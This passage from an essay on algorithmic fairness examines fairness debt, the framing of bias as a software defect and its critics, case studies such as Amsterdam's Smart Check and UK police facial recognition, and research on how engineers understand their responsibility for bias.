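A company may accept a report and still put off the repair. Engineers call the future cost of a quick, inferior solution "technical debt". *Software Fairness Debt* (2024) extended the idea to unfairness. In *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt*, de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues (2024) define fairness debt as decisions that bring short-term benefits but make later correction costly or impractical, with serious effects on society.

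The clearest case is a known unfairness that a team leaves for later. If the developer of the hiring screen finds the gap but waits four hiring rounds to replace the label, about 80 qualified people from group B, instead of 20, will miss the shortlist because of the disparity. A bias in the requirements can also lead to biases in design and testing, according to *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026). For example, if the requirements don't include equal false negative rates, the team won't plan a test for them.

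A team can accumulate this debt without knowing it, since the causes include developers' assumptions and unrepresentative data. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) identifies six warning signs, some technical and some human, that practitioners associate with possible sources of the debt. *Bita* (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) describes a chatbot that looks for gaps in test plans. When given the plan for a sign language translation program, the chatbot flagged the lack of tests with older signers.

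Comparing unfairness to financial debt is misleading in one respect, because a borrower normally pays the interest on a loan, but here the applicants bear the harm, and they never agreed to lend anything. Saying "We have some fairness debt" can therefore sound more responsible than it is.

Recording unfairness as technical debt creates evidence. A developer who never noticed the gap may or may not have been careless, but one who filed a report in March, marked it "fix later" and released the screen in April knew about the risk and chose to accept it. The risk of creating such evidence could tempt companies not to test at all, which is a good reason to require tests and records.

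De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 22 people who worked on AI projects. One said that when bias appears after release, it becomes "a crisis management situation", in which the team makes clear that a solution is on the way. While the team searched the research literature for other models, the client kept asking, "Okay, but what about the software?" People whom a biased system has turned down usually can't press the team in this way.

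### When repairs come with answers

A company can be good at fixing unfairness without being accountable to anyone, as Alder was when it quietly corrected its hiring screen. For a process for fixing defects to also provide accountability, it needs an outside reporter, a public requirement, a named owner, a deadline and redress for past harm.

Outside reporters matter because a company's own testers can't force it to explain itself. Outsiders need enough access to check their suspicions. They also need someone to appeal to if the company rejects a sound report, so that the company isn't the only judge of its own conduct.

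The requirement has to be public before anyone complains. The maker of the health score could have replied, truthfully, that its product predicted cost equally well for both races. The company accepted that the score should reflect illness, but a less cooperative one might not have, and a published requirement would have made that standard harder to dispute.

A bug needs a named owner because noticing it doesn't get it fixed. Luu points out that for years Google Maps estimated journey times from current traffic, without allowing for how traffic would change during the trip. Many people who worked on the product drove to work and could see the error. The hiring case should probably have two owners, one at the developer who can replace the label and one at the employer who can stop using the screen.

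Missing a deadline should have a consequence. New York's regulators gave UnitedHealth a choice between defending its algorithm and withdrawing it, and an employer could similarly promise to suspend its screening algorithm if it hasn't answered a report within 60 days. The employer would have to reply to every serious report but not agree with all of them, because some will be wrong. Cattell and colleagues note that a report of bias can itself be biased.

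Of these conditions, engineers are most likely to overlook redress, because they normally close a bug report once the corrected version is out. Many patients who missed extra care because of the health score would still have been ill when the researchers found a better label. The health systems could have run their old records through the corrected score and offered extra care to those the first version had passed over.

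## What the defect framing leaves out

Suppose the developer of the hiring screen publishes its requirement, accepts reports from outsiders, replaces the label by the deadline and compensates the people the old screen wronged. Some critics would still object, because nobody had to ask whether employers should use such a screen at all.

### Whether to build the system at all

In *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued that the search for measurable versions of fairness had narrowed how engineers, lawyers and journalists think about ethics. Nissenbaum had earlier listed freedom from bias among the tests a computer system should pass. They give the example of a facial recognition system that works poorly on women of colour because its training data contains too few of them. Adding more photographs would correct the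 errors, but it would also make the system a better tool for watching those women. Powles and Nissenbaum would first ask whether anyone should build such a system, and who gets to decide.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness isn't a property of an algorithm. Error rates describe only the algorithm, but fair treatment depends on the whole organisation that makes the decision, including what its staff do with the output and whether anyone can appeal.

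He is especially critical of hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video interview, one product gave the candidate a much higher score.

A useless product can pass a bias audit. If the employer in the hiring example picked a quarter of each group by lottery, both groups would have a false negative rate of 75%, a false positive rate of 25% and precision of 50%. Every measure would match, but the employer would have learned nothing about any applicant. Narayanan calls the audits "a bandage for a bandage" because they distract from the software, which itself distracts from a hiring process that doesn't work.

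A tool's purpose can be the main problem in criminal justice too. Narayanan cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded from the answers that even a short detention is a grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If they are right, equalizing COMPAS's error rates would not address the greater wrong, which is the detention itself.

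But the definition of a bug doesn't limit requirements to gaps between groups. An employer can require that a hiring screen clearly beat a lottery, and withdraw it if it doesn't. Looking for defects sometimes does end a project. One of Narayanan's examples is Amazon, which scrapped a résumé screener after finding it was biased against women. He credits fairness campaigners with the public pressure behind such successes, and admits that it's hard to test whether small fixes delay deeper reforms. I find this reply convincing where the person who sets the requirement can also cancel the project, but an engineer whose job is to close the gap in the hiring screen usually can't cancel it.

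### A corrected model in an unfair institution

Programmers manage complicated systems by abstraction, treating a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues argue that this habit misleads people who work on fairness, because what surrounds the model largely determines what happens to people. One of the five "traps" they describe is the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold.

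Suppose the corrected hiring screen shortlists 80 of the 200 qualified people in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B. The managers who gave the slanted ratings then interview them and hire half of those from A but only a quarter of those from B, which makes 40 hires from A and 10 from B. A qualified person from A is therefore twice as likely to get a job as one from B, even though the screen has no fairness bug.

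In a similar case, research that Narayanan quotes found that white defendants benefited more than Black defendants when Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions. Within any one county the two groups gained about equally, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Testing the scores alone would not have revealed this difference between judges.

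Selbst and colleagues also warn of a "ripple effect" trap, in which developers forget that a new tool changes the people who use it. Recruiters who once read every application may stop reading the ones with low scores. In the formalism trap, developers treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness, although fairness also depends on procedure, such as whether a rejected applicant can challenge the decision. Narayanan finds that it has been much harder to get organisations to offer meaningful appeals than to get them to fix statistical gaps. Appeals need staff, and organisations often automate decisions to save on staff.

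An engineer can answer that the employer should test the whole hiring process, not just the screen. A test that required equal hiring rates for qualified people would trace the problem to the interviews. Correcting the screen also raised the number of qualified people from B who got jobs from 5 to 10, even with the same managers. But the developer can't correct the employer's managers, so the bug report has to go to somebody outside engineering who is willing to act on it.

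### When the unfair result is normal

The word "bug" also suggests an exception to how things usually work. In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin argues that people dismiss racist results as glitches, brief interruptions of a harmless system, when they are often signs of how the system ordinarily operates. Meredith Broussard, a data journalist, argues in *More than a Glitch* (2023) that such biases are present from the start and that a quick code update can't remove them. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (Zajko, 2020) adds that sociologists already have more specific terms and theories for how societies keep reproducing inequality.

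An example from Toronto shows how a procedure can discriminate while working as intended, with no faulty data to correct. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes how school boards there assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order during the pandemic. The boards hired teachers late, and the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait an extra two weeks. The great majority of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian.

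A common flaw can still be a bug. If every payroll program in a country paid overtime after 45 hours when the law said 40, they would all be defective. The Toronto sorting would also be defective under a requirement that no ethnic group wait longer for school than another, however ordinary its causes.

Benjamin and Broussard make a stronger case about what happens after the repair. If managers at many companies underrate group B for the same reasons, each developer can fix its own screen and close the report, but the next employer's ratings will have the same slant. A company that keeps receiving similar reports should look for a common cause, which may lie well outside its software.

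### Blaming the world

Insisting that bias comes from society also risks letting a company agree and then do nothing, a worry Edenberg and Wood (2023) raise in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*. They respond partly to the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London, who use "bias" neutrally for any deviation from a standard and distinguish five kinds, such as bias in the training data and bias in how people interpret the output. In this sense, some bias is harmless and some is useful, as when a developer deliberately skews a model to offset a prejudice.

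Edenberg and Wood agree that such distinctions help people locate a harm. But if every deviation is a bias, nobody can eliminate bias, and a company can treat the public's demand for unbiased software as a request for "round squares".

Edenberg and Wood's main example is Lensa, an app that in 2022 began turning users' selfies into artistic portraits. One reporter, an Asian woman, got topless and sexualised pictures, while her male colleagues were depicted as astronauts and warriors. The app's maker, Prisma Labs, made adult images harder to produce and explained on its website that the underlying model, Stable Diffusion, had learned from unfiltered internet content and so reflected human biases. This was true, but someone chose to train the model on unfiltered content, and Prisma Labs chose to build on it. Edenberg and Wood think anyone could have predicted what would happen.

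The finer vocabulary is needed to tell who should act. If the sexualised pictures came from the original training, the makers of Stable Diffusion need to change something, and if they came from the retraining on selfies, Prisma Labs does. Edenberg and Wood also concede that their preferred language of justice can lead to endless debates, which companies may also cite as an excuse. The finer terms become an excuse only when someone assumes that where a bias arose settles who should have prevented it.

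### The PULSE dispute

Two prominent researchers argued about this in June 2020. PULSE, a program developed by researchers at Duke University, sharpens blurred photographs of faces. It searches the realistic faces that another model can generate for one that, when blurred, matches the photograph. Many faces can match the same blurred photograph. When someone entered a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama, PULSE returned a white man.

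Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said that the same system, trained on pictures from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that she was tired of this framing and that biased datasets don't account for all the harms of machine learning. LeCun answered that he had never called data the only cause. He added that careful data selection matters more for engineers who build products than for researchers, because bias does more damage in a product than in a paper.

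So the claim about the cause of the bias also became a claim about who had to deal with it. If the fault is in the data, the people who design and publish the algorithm have little to answer for. LeCun had a point about products, since a deployed system can hurt far more people than a demonstration. But the researchers behind PULSE also decided which face model to use, and engineers build products from published research. In *Power, Harms, and Data*, Loukides (2020) thought the more important question was why the data is biased.

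Data wasn't the only technical factor either. The artist Mario Klingemann reported that he got more varied faces from the same blurred picture by starting the search from different random points, without changing the training data.

Stinson splits the dispute into two questions: where in the system the bias lies, and who, if anyone, is responsible for it. Answering one doesn't settle the other. For the second question, Stinson uses the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is being unaware of a risk one should have known about.

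| Case | Where the bias lay | What Stinson concludes about responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Facial analysis that fails on Black women | Data collection | Often systemic, and not the fault of individual researchers |
| A program meant to detect criminals from their faces | Choice of problem | Negligence |
| YouTube recommendations that maximise clicks and viewing time | Algorithm design | No evidence that the team foresaw the spread of radical content |
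| Grades for cancelled UK exams in 2020 | Model building | The designers probably never considered a talented pupil at a weak school |

In the exam case, officials used a model to adjust the grades teachers gave students, based on each school's past results. If nobody at a school had ever earned the top grade, the model could not give it to anyone there. The data covered every school, so collecting more would not have helped. LeCun's remedy fits the first row of the table much better than the last.

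### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found real problems. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant and leaving out nationality, age and gender.

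The city then tried the model on real applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original version. A false positive here is a flagged application that didn't deserve an investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
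| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would face the same burden of needless investigations. By that measure, the model treated non-Dutch applicants about 30% worse, and it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. By precision, however, it treated Dutch applicants worse, because a larger share of the flags against them were mistakes.

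To correct this, the engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had deserved an investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among people who hadn't, they did the opposite. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared. But the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city hadn't checked for it. In *Researchworthiness*, an entry in its public register, the Municipality of Amsterdam wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

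In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was too low, which the city could easily have changed, but finds the reversal harder to explain.

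Some of the new gap may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. Even if the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large would appear in about one pilot in 13. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to keep testing for about another year. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias.

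In March 2022, long before the pilot, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had told the city to stop. They argued that the scheme was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This was an objection to the system's purpose, as in Powles and Nissenbaum, but the city went ahead anyway. It later stopped because of a bias test, which counts in favour of the defect framing.

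The city tested Smart Check far more strictly than the process it was meant to replace. It then went back to its caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch applicants. It has postponed a promised report on caseworker bias several times. The case seems to fit what Selbst and colleagues call the framing trap. The caseworkers' figures are harder to reconcile with Benjamin's and Broussard's arguments, because the bias ran against Dutch nationals rather than the migrants whom one would expect Dutch society to disadvantage.

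### Facial recognition in UK policing

Officials in Amsterdam withdrew a system when they found it was biased. UK police chiefs gave up a partial remedy for a biased system.

Police forces use facial recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect with about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores how similar two faces are and returns the photographs that score above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong matches but misses more right ones.

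Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports false positive identification rates from tests by the National Physical Laboratory: 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who weren't in the database would produce about 550 false alarms if the people were Black and 4 if they were white.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, worked out from internal documents who had known about this:

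| When | Who knew, and what they did |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The Home Office's own tests found more false positives for women than for men, and results that varied by race |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learned that the system was biased, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold |
| The following month | The council reversed its order after forces complained |
| December 2025 | The Home Office published the laboratory's findings |

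The higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%, or from about 14,000 searches a month to 3,500. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. That was a real loss if many of the missing matches were correct, but the number of leads alone doesn't show how many were.

The council and the Home Office refused to say which threshold police now use. The data protection regulator couldn't question the council's decision at the time because nobody had told it about the bias. The regulator's deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that she had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Elected police commissioners also criticised how forces had deployed the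 technology in the *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* (Preston, Lowe and colleagues).

Engineers had found and measured the defect, and the police had a way to reduce it. After the reversal, "bug" no longer described the bias well, because the council knew about it and chose to accept more of it in return for more leads. In Stinson's terms, the bias was in the algorithm and its settings, while responsibility lay with the council that lowered the threshold and the Home Office that supplied the system. Whether they were reckless depends on whether the risk was reasonable, and they should have had to argue that in public. Wilding and Boffey's account names the council but no individual who made the decision.

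The Home Office replied that trained staff check every match and that police treat matches as leads, never as evidence. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many innocent people they questioned. A year later the police inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know that matches weren't evidence, and that some had acted on matches without enough further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

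The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups. Even an algorithm that treated all groups equally would not settle whose faces the police may search, and the inspectors found custody photographs that forces should have deleted. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces an independent watchdog for police technology. The watchdog could be the forum that was missing in 2024, provided the police have to tell it what they know.

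### Responsibility that everyone shares

In the police case, an identifiable body made an identifiable decision. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young was interested in injustices that have neither. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy can't afford to live near her job, so she spends her savings on a car. She then finds a flat but can't pay the three months' rent the landlord wants in advance, and she may become homeless. The landlords, the developer and her employer may all have acted lawfully and in the usual way.

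Young calls this structural injustice. She reserves blame for wrongs that have a culprit. For structural injustice, she thinks everyone whose ordinary actions help sustain it shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. People with more power, more privilege, more to gain from change or a better ability to organise have a larger part to play.

Young's view challenges both framings. Suppose every manager rates people fairly, but only 30% of group B's applicants are qualified because their schools were worse. The hiring screen can meet a demanding fairness requirement, and the employer can give a regulator an honest and satisfactory account of it, but group B will still get fewer jobs. Although there is no bug to fix or misconduct to judge, on Young's view the employer should still do something, perhaps by joining other employers to pay for training.

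The worry is that if everyone shares responsibility, nobody will be held accountable. After journalists published the Smart Check story, a spokesperson for Amsterdam said that the national welfare system "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". That may well be true, and Young would want the city to notice it. But by saying so, the city also passes responsibility to the national government, which could pass it on to voters.

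Martha Nussbaum raised a related objection in her foreword to Young's book. She argued that someone who has a responsibility to act and lets the time for acting pass is then at fault. Without that step, Young's responsibility always lies in the future, and no one is ever at fault for failing to meet it.

I think Nussbaum is right, and her point suggests how to keep what is valuable in Young. People can answer for a shared responsibility once they divide it into tasks and set dates. Amsterdam can't rewrite national welfare law, but it can press for changes. It could also look for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied, as suggested by Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who opposed Smart Check. And the city council can set a date for the postponed report on the caseworkers and question the responsible official if it doesn't arrive.

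## What developers take themselves to be responsible for

Dividing a shared responsibility into tasks helps only if people accept the tasks as theirs. Before training the hiring screen, someone at the developer could have asked how the managers arrived at their ratings. Whether anyone asks depends partly on what engineers think their job includes. Researchers have studied this through surveys and interviews, and have run two experiments to test what changes the behaviour of engineers and managers.

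### Engineers who think technology can't be biased

The sociologist Erin Cech asked practising engineers whether technologies can be biased and whether dealing with bias is part of their professional responsibility. About a third did not believe that technology could be biased, according to Vinson's *Who is responsible for eliminating technology bias?*, an article from Cech's university. An engineer who believes this has no reason to compare false negative rates between groups. If someone reports a gap, she will probably look for an explanation other than bias.

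The answers may partly reflect the wording. Hugues Bersini, who denied that AI can be racist, could say in a survey that technology has no biases and still agree that a chatbot shouldn't offer safety tips to someone who mentions an Algerian companion. Vinson doesn't give the exact questions or the number of engineers who answered, so it's hard to tell how many of the third deny the harm and how many only dislike the word. The University of Michigan lists a forthcoming paper by Cech, *When the Watchdogs Look Away*, on how engineers grapple with bias in technology.

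Cech also found that engineers who draw a sharp line between technical work and social, political or cultural concerns were significantly less likely than others to recognise bias in technology, or to think that dealing with it was part of their job. Either belief could have come first, since an engineer may ignore bias because she learned that social questions are someone else's job, or may call it a social question because she would rather not deal with it.

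Cech's earlier research gives some support to the idea that engineers learn this. She followed engineering students from their first year of college into their early careers and found that they became less engaged with ethics and public welfare. With the engineering professor Cynthia Finelli, she also found that engineers who had studied these subjects in their core engineering courses were more likely to recognise such responsibilities later. Separate electives and workplace training didn't have the same association. But people who already cared about public welfare may have paid more attention in class or remembered the lessons better.

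Separating technical from social work could make engineers more or less receptive to the defect framing. An engineer who accepts only technical tasks might ignore a complaint about discrimination but accept a bug report about a 20-point gap in false negative rates, because she sees correcting errors as her job. Or she might reject the bug report too, because she considers equal error rates a political demand rather than a proper requirement. Cech's result fits the second possibility a little better, since these engineers were less likely to see any bias at all. But the questions Vinson describes were about bias, not bugs.

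### Whose job it is

In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) studied how one large South American software company tests its AI products for bias. They started by interviewing testers, who normally check software. They soon learned that data scientists were testing models and datasets, programmers were testing pieces of code, and designers were checking screens and interactions for bias, so they interviewed them too. The designers were ahead of the research literature, in which Chen and colleagues had found no fairness tests of user interfaces.

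The researchers interviewed 22 people from four projects, including a sign language translator and a facial recognition system, and asked them, among other things, "Who is responsible for testing bias in your project?" Participants had no standard method for testing fairness and improvised, repeating and adjusting their tests as they went. Time was short, the data was often poor, and some teams knew little about fairness. The interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes. Participants were volunteers or colleagues recommended by volunteers, so people with no interest in fairness could easily stay out of the study.

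Spreading the work over several jobs can help, because a designer notices things that a data scientist doesn't. It can also lead each person to rely on the others. Suppose five people could check where the managers' ratings came from, and each has a 30% chance of doing so. The chance that nobody checks is about 17%. If each person's chance falls to 10% because they assume somebody else will check, the chance that nobody does rises to 59%. If the check instead belonged to a single named owner who did it four times out of five, the chance that it was missed would be 20%.

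A larger survey suggests that people in different jobs understand the work differently. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, recruited through an online research panel and AI developer forums. Managers and requirements analysts were more likely than others to write ethical guidelines into the development process, and they often led risk assessments. Developers evaluated the model's outputs or compared its performance across populations. Security and privacy staff mostly kept to encryption and access control.

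All of these people could do their part well without examining the ratings. In the hiring case, the manager could write a guideline against discrimination, the developer could compare the groups' error rates using the slanted ratings, and the security team could encrypt the files. The developer's comparison would show no gap, as in the test file described at the start. It isn't obviously anyone's job to ask how supervisors produced the ratings.

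Role was a major predictor of what people did about ethical principles, but familiarity with the principles varied more within roles than between them. The best predictor of familiarity was knowledge of government initiatives, particularly the European Union's AI Act. This might be because regulation teaches people ethics, or because people interested in ethics read about regulation. The sample leans heavily towards North America and Europe, with only 16 of the 411 people who gave their location in Asia. The findings also rely on participants' unchecked descriptions of their own practices.

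Baldwin and colleagues cite a study of 100 AI practitioners by Pant and colleagues, which found that unclear boundaries between roles left people unsure who was responsible. The practitioners often passed accountability to users or to senior management. A senior manager can stop a release, but a rejected job applicant can't even inspect the ratings.

Developers assemble much of modern software from parts that other people made, which makes it easier to see harm as someone else's responsibility. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects for a study of "dislocated accountabilities". The engineers often thought that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their power, abilities or responsibility. Someone who built a general-purpose component might leave questions about harm to whoever turned it into a product,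 while the product's maker might expect the component's developer to have dealt with them already. Widder and Nafus attribute this to modular work, which lets people build something useful without knowing much about what happens before or after their part.

This is close to what Ladd called task responsibility, but the engineers' answer is more than an excuse. The developer of a general-purpose ranking program can't measure false negative rates for every employer that might use it, but she can find out how the program behaves when the training labels favour one group, and warn users about it. Widder and Nafus recommend roughly this approach, in which people answer for what they can see and do from their own position, and for their relations with the people whose work comes before and after theirs. Engineers will leave many answers blank on a checklist that asks each of them to foresee every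 harm.

A vague fairness requirement makes it easier for developers to leave fairness to someone else. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, discuss a requirement that a loan system treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". A lender has to consider an applicant's finances, so a developer can't tell from this requirement what the software should do or how to test it.

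The three researchers interviewed 26 practitioners, whose projects and experience covered 23 countries. Many at first confused fairness with accuracy, but later discussed data quality, sensitive attributes and ethical accountability. They described sensible measures, such as balancing and cleaning the data, but teams applied them inconsistently and left gaps in the documentation. Teams often gave fairness a lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features.

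A developer who thinks an accurate screen is a fair one doesn't believe she is neglecting anything. The client asked for accuracy, and she has measured and improved it. To change her mind, someone would have to show her a requirement that the accurate screen fails. Twenty-six interviews can't establish how common such developers are, but they do suggest that a developer can believe her work is finished when a requirement is missing.

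### Seeing a problem and being unable to act

Some developers notice unfairness but leave it alone. In September 2026, the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* reported interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily identified problems such as unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted to introduce but couldn't. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, says the engineers worked in organisations "where raising concerns costs you professionally".

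This seems to contradict Cech's finding that a third of engineers deny that technology can be biased, but both findings could be true because the two studies asked different people. Cech surveyed engineers in general, while Vlasceanu interviewed people who build AI and had agreed to a long conversation about its ethics. Engineers who think the subject is nonsense were probably less willing to take part. If both findings are true, a company would need to persuade some of its engineers that bias exists and give others permission to act on it.

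People also have a reason to describe themselves as aware but powerless, because it makes having done nothing look better. The Manchester announcement doesn't mention checking whether the engineers had raised their concerns, or what happened when they did. The researchers plan a larger survey, which could usefully ask each engineer what specific concern they last raised, whom they told, and what that person did next.

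Malone-Gawu (2025) found similar views in interviews with nine practitioners for a doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm*, which also drew on documents and published cases. The practitioners said that technical corrections alone couldn't make a system fair, and that organisations put speed before reflection and seldom enforced ethical standards. Several wanted common rules from outside, such as the European Union's, because otherwise they had to argue for fairness against deadlines and budgets. These practitioners therefore found the defect framing insufficient. But the sample was small, and Malone-Gawu designed the study around a theory of how overlapping forms of social power produce inequality, which may have steered the interviews towards structural causes.

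Engineers also need more power to resolve some concerns than others. In 2023, Widder, Zhen and colleagues reported the ethical concerns of 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees on five continents. Unlike most earlier researchers, they let participants say what worried them instead of asking about a principle such as fairness. The concerns ranged from bugs that an engineer could fix to the company's purpose. An engineer who finds that a screening tool penalises women can often correct it as part of her normal work, but if she thinks nobody should build the tool, she has no equivalent procedure and may have to choose between arguing with her boss and leaving.

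This suggests one way the defect framing might limit what people feel responsible for. Engineers can file "the false negative rates differ by 20 points" in a bug tracker, but there is no obvious place in it for "we shouldn't sell this to employers". Over time, they may come to regard the concerns they can file as their job and the rest as private opinions. This is a guess, because none of these interviews compared engineers who had such a procedure with engineers who didn't.

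People whose official job is to prevent harm have similar trouble. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 industry professionals who worked on fairness or responsible AI. The most common complaints were a lack of accountability, badly informed trade-offs with performance, and incentives that conflicted with the work. Decision-makers reacted only to outside pressure. At a workshop about the early results, participants proposed letting people at several levels of an organisation veto a product.

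A veto would give engineers more power to act on the problems they notice. It would also make excuses harder. An engineer without a veto can truthfully say that she warned her manager and the manager released the screen anyway. If she has a veto and doesn't use it, someone can ask her why. Some engineers might not want that power, especially if using it would damage their careers, so a company would also have to protect those who used it.

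Rakova and colleagues interviewed people who already wanted their companies to do more, and who may have underrated what their managers did without being pushed. Still, the study's account of outside pressure fits the cases of the health score and the "Gorillas" label, in which the companies acted after outsiders found the problem.

### Four hundred engineers and a maths test

An experiment can separate an engineer's sense of responsibility from her data, pay and training by varying them one at a time, which interviews can't do because all of these come with the job. For *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 machine learning engineers each build a model to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of information on a job application. Each engineer then applied the model to 20,000 new people, which produced 8.2 million predictions in total.

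The data came from an international survey of adults' skills, so the researchers knew everyone's real score. They could also change only a person's recorded sex and see whether the prediction changed, much as Themis does with decisions.

They assigned the engineers to four groups at random:

| Training data | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | The comparison group |
| Skewed | A plain reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate, mainly because the predictions varied less |
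| Skewed | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting skewed samples | Less bias from engineers who understood the paper, but most didn't follow it and did worse than the reminder group |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |

In their registered plan, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) called the skewed data a "dataset of convenience". It contained people who fitted the stereotypes about who is good at maths. The engineers earned grades or prizes for accurate predictions about a representative population, so they stood to lose by ignoring the skew. The researchers also varied the rewards within each group; for students, they changed the accuracy needed to pass and the extra credit for doing better.

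Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions, but about a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with representative data spent more hours on their models and responded more to larger rewards. The researchers' explanation is that an extra hour achieves more when the data is good, so engineers are more willing to put it in.

This makes it harder to divide the blame between the people who supply the data and the people who use it. If an employer supplies poor records and gets a careless model, the developer is responsible for the carelessness, but the poor records may have encouraged it. Suppose better data would have reduced the average error for women by 15 points. About 10 of those points would come from the data itself and 5 from the extra effort developers make when the data is better. An employer that offers the developer a bonus for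 fairness but keeps the bad data may get less for its money than it expects.

Understanding the result for the reminder requires distinguishing bias from variance. Bias is the predictions' average error in one direction, and variance measures how widely they scatter around their own average. The average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance.

Suppose a group of women would each score 280 on the test. Without a reminder, engineers' models predict an average of 260 for them, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The average squared error is 20² + 30², or 1,300. If the reminder makes engineers more careful and reduces the standard deviation to 20 points, the error falls to 20² + 20², or 800, but the models still underrate these women by 20 points on average.

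The more accurate models could even do them more harm. If an employer interviews everyone with a predicted score of at least 270, and the predictions follow a bell curve, the first set of models turns down about 63% of these women, all of whom deserve an interview. The second set turns down about 69%, because less scatter means fewer lucky overestimates. An engineer who had taken the reminder seriously could see the improved accuracy and reasonably believe she had done what she was reminded to do.

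In this experiment, making people more conscientious didn't remove the bias, and telling them how to remove it worked only for those who understood the instructions. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had written in the plan that programmers might not understand the new techniques, or might ignore them or apply them wrongly. This is a problem for Gotterbarn's hope that a stronger sense of responsibility would prevent disasters. It also counts against publishing a repair method and assuming that developers will use it.

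The researchers found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities, or showed less implicit bias on a psychological test wrote less biased code. The finding about minorities is weak because only about 5% of the engineers (about 20 people) were Black or Latino.

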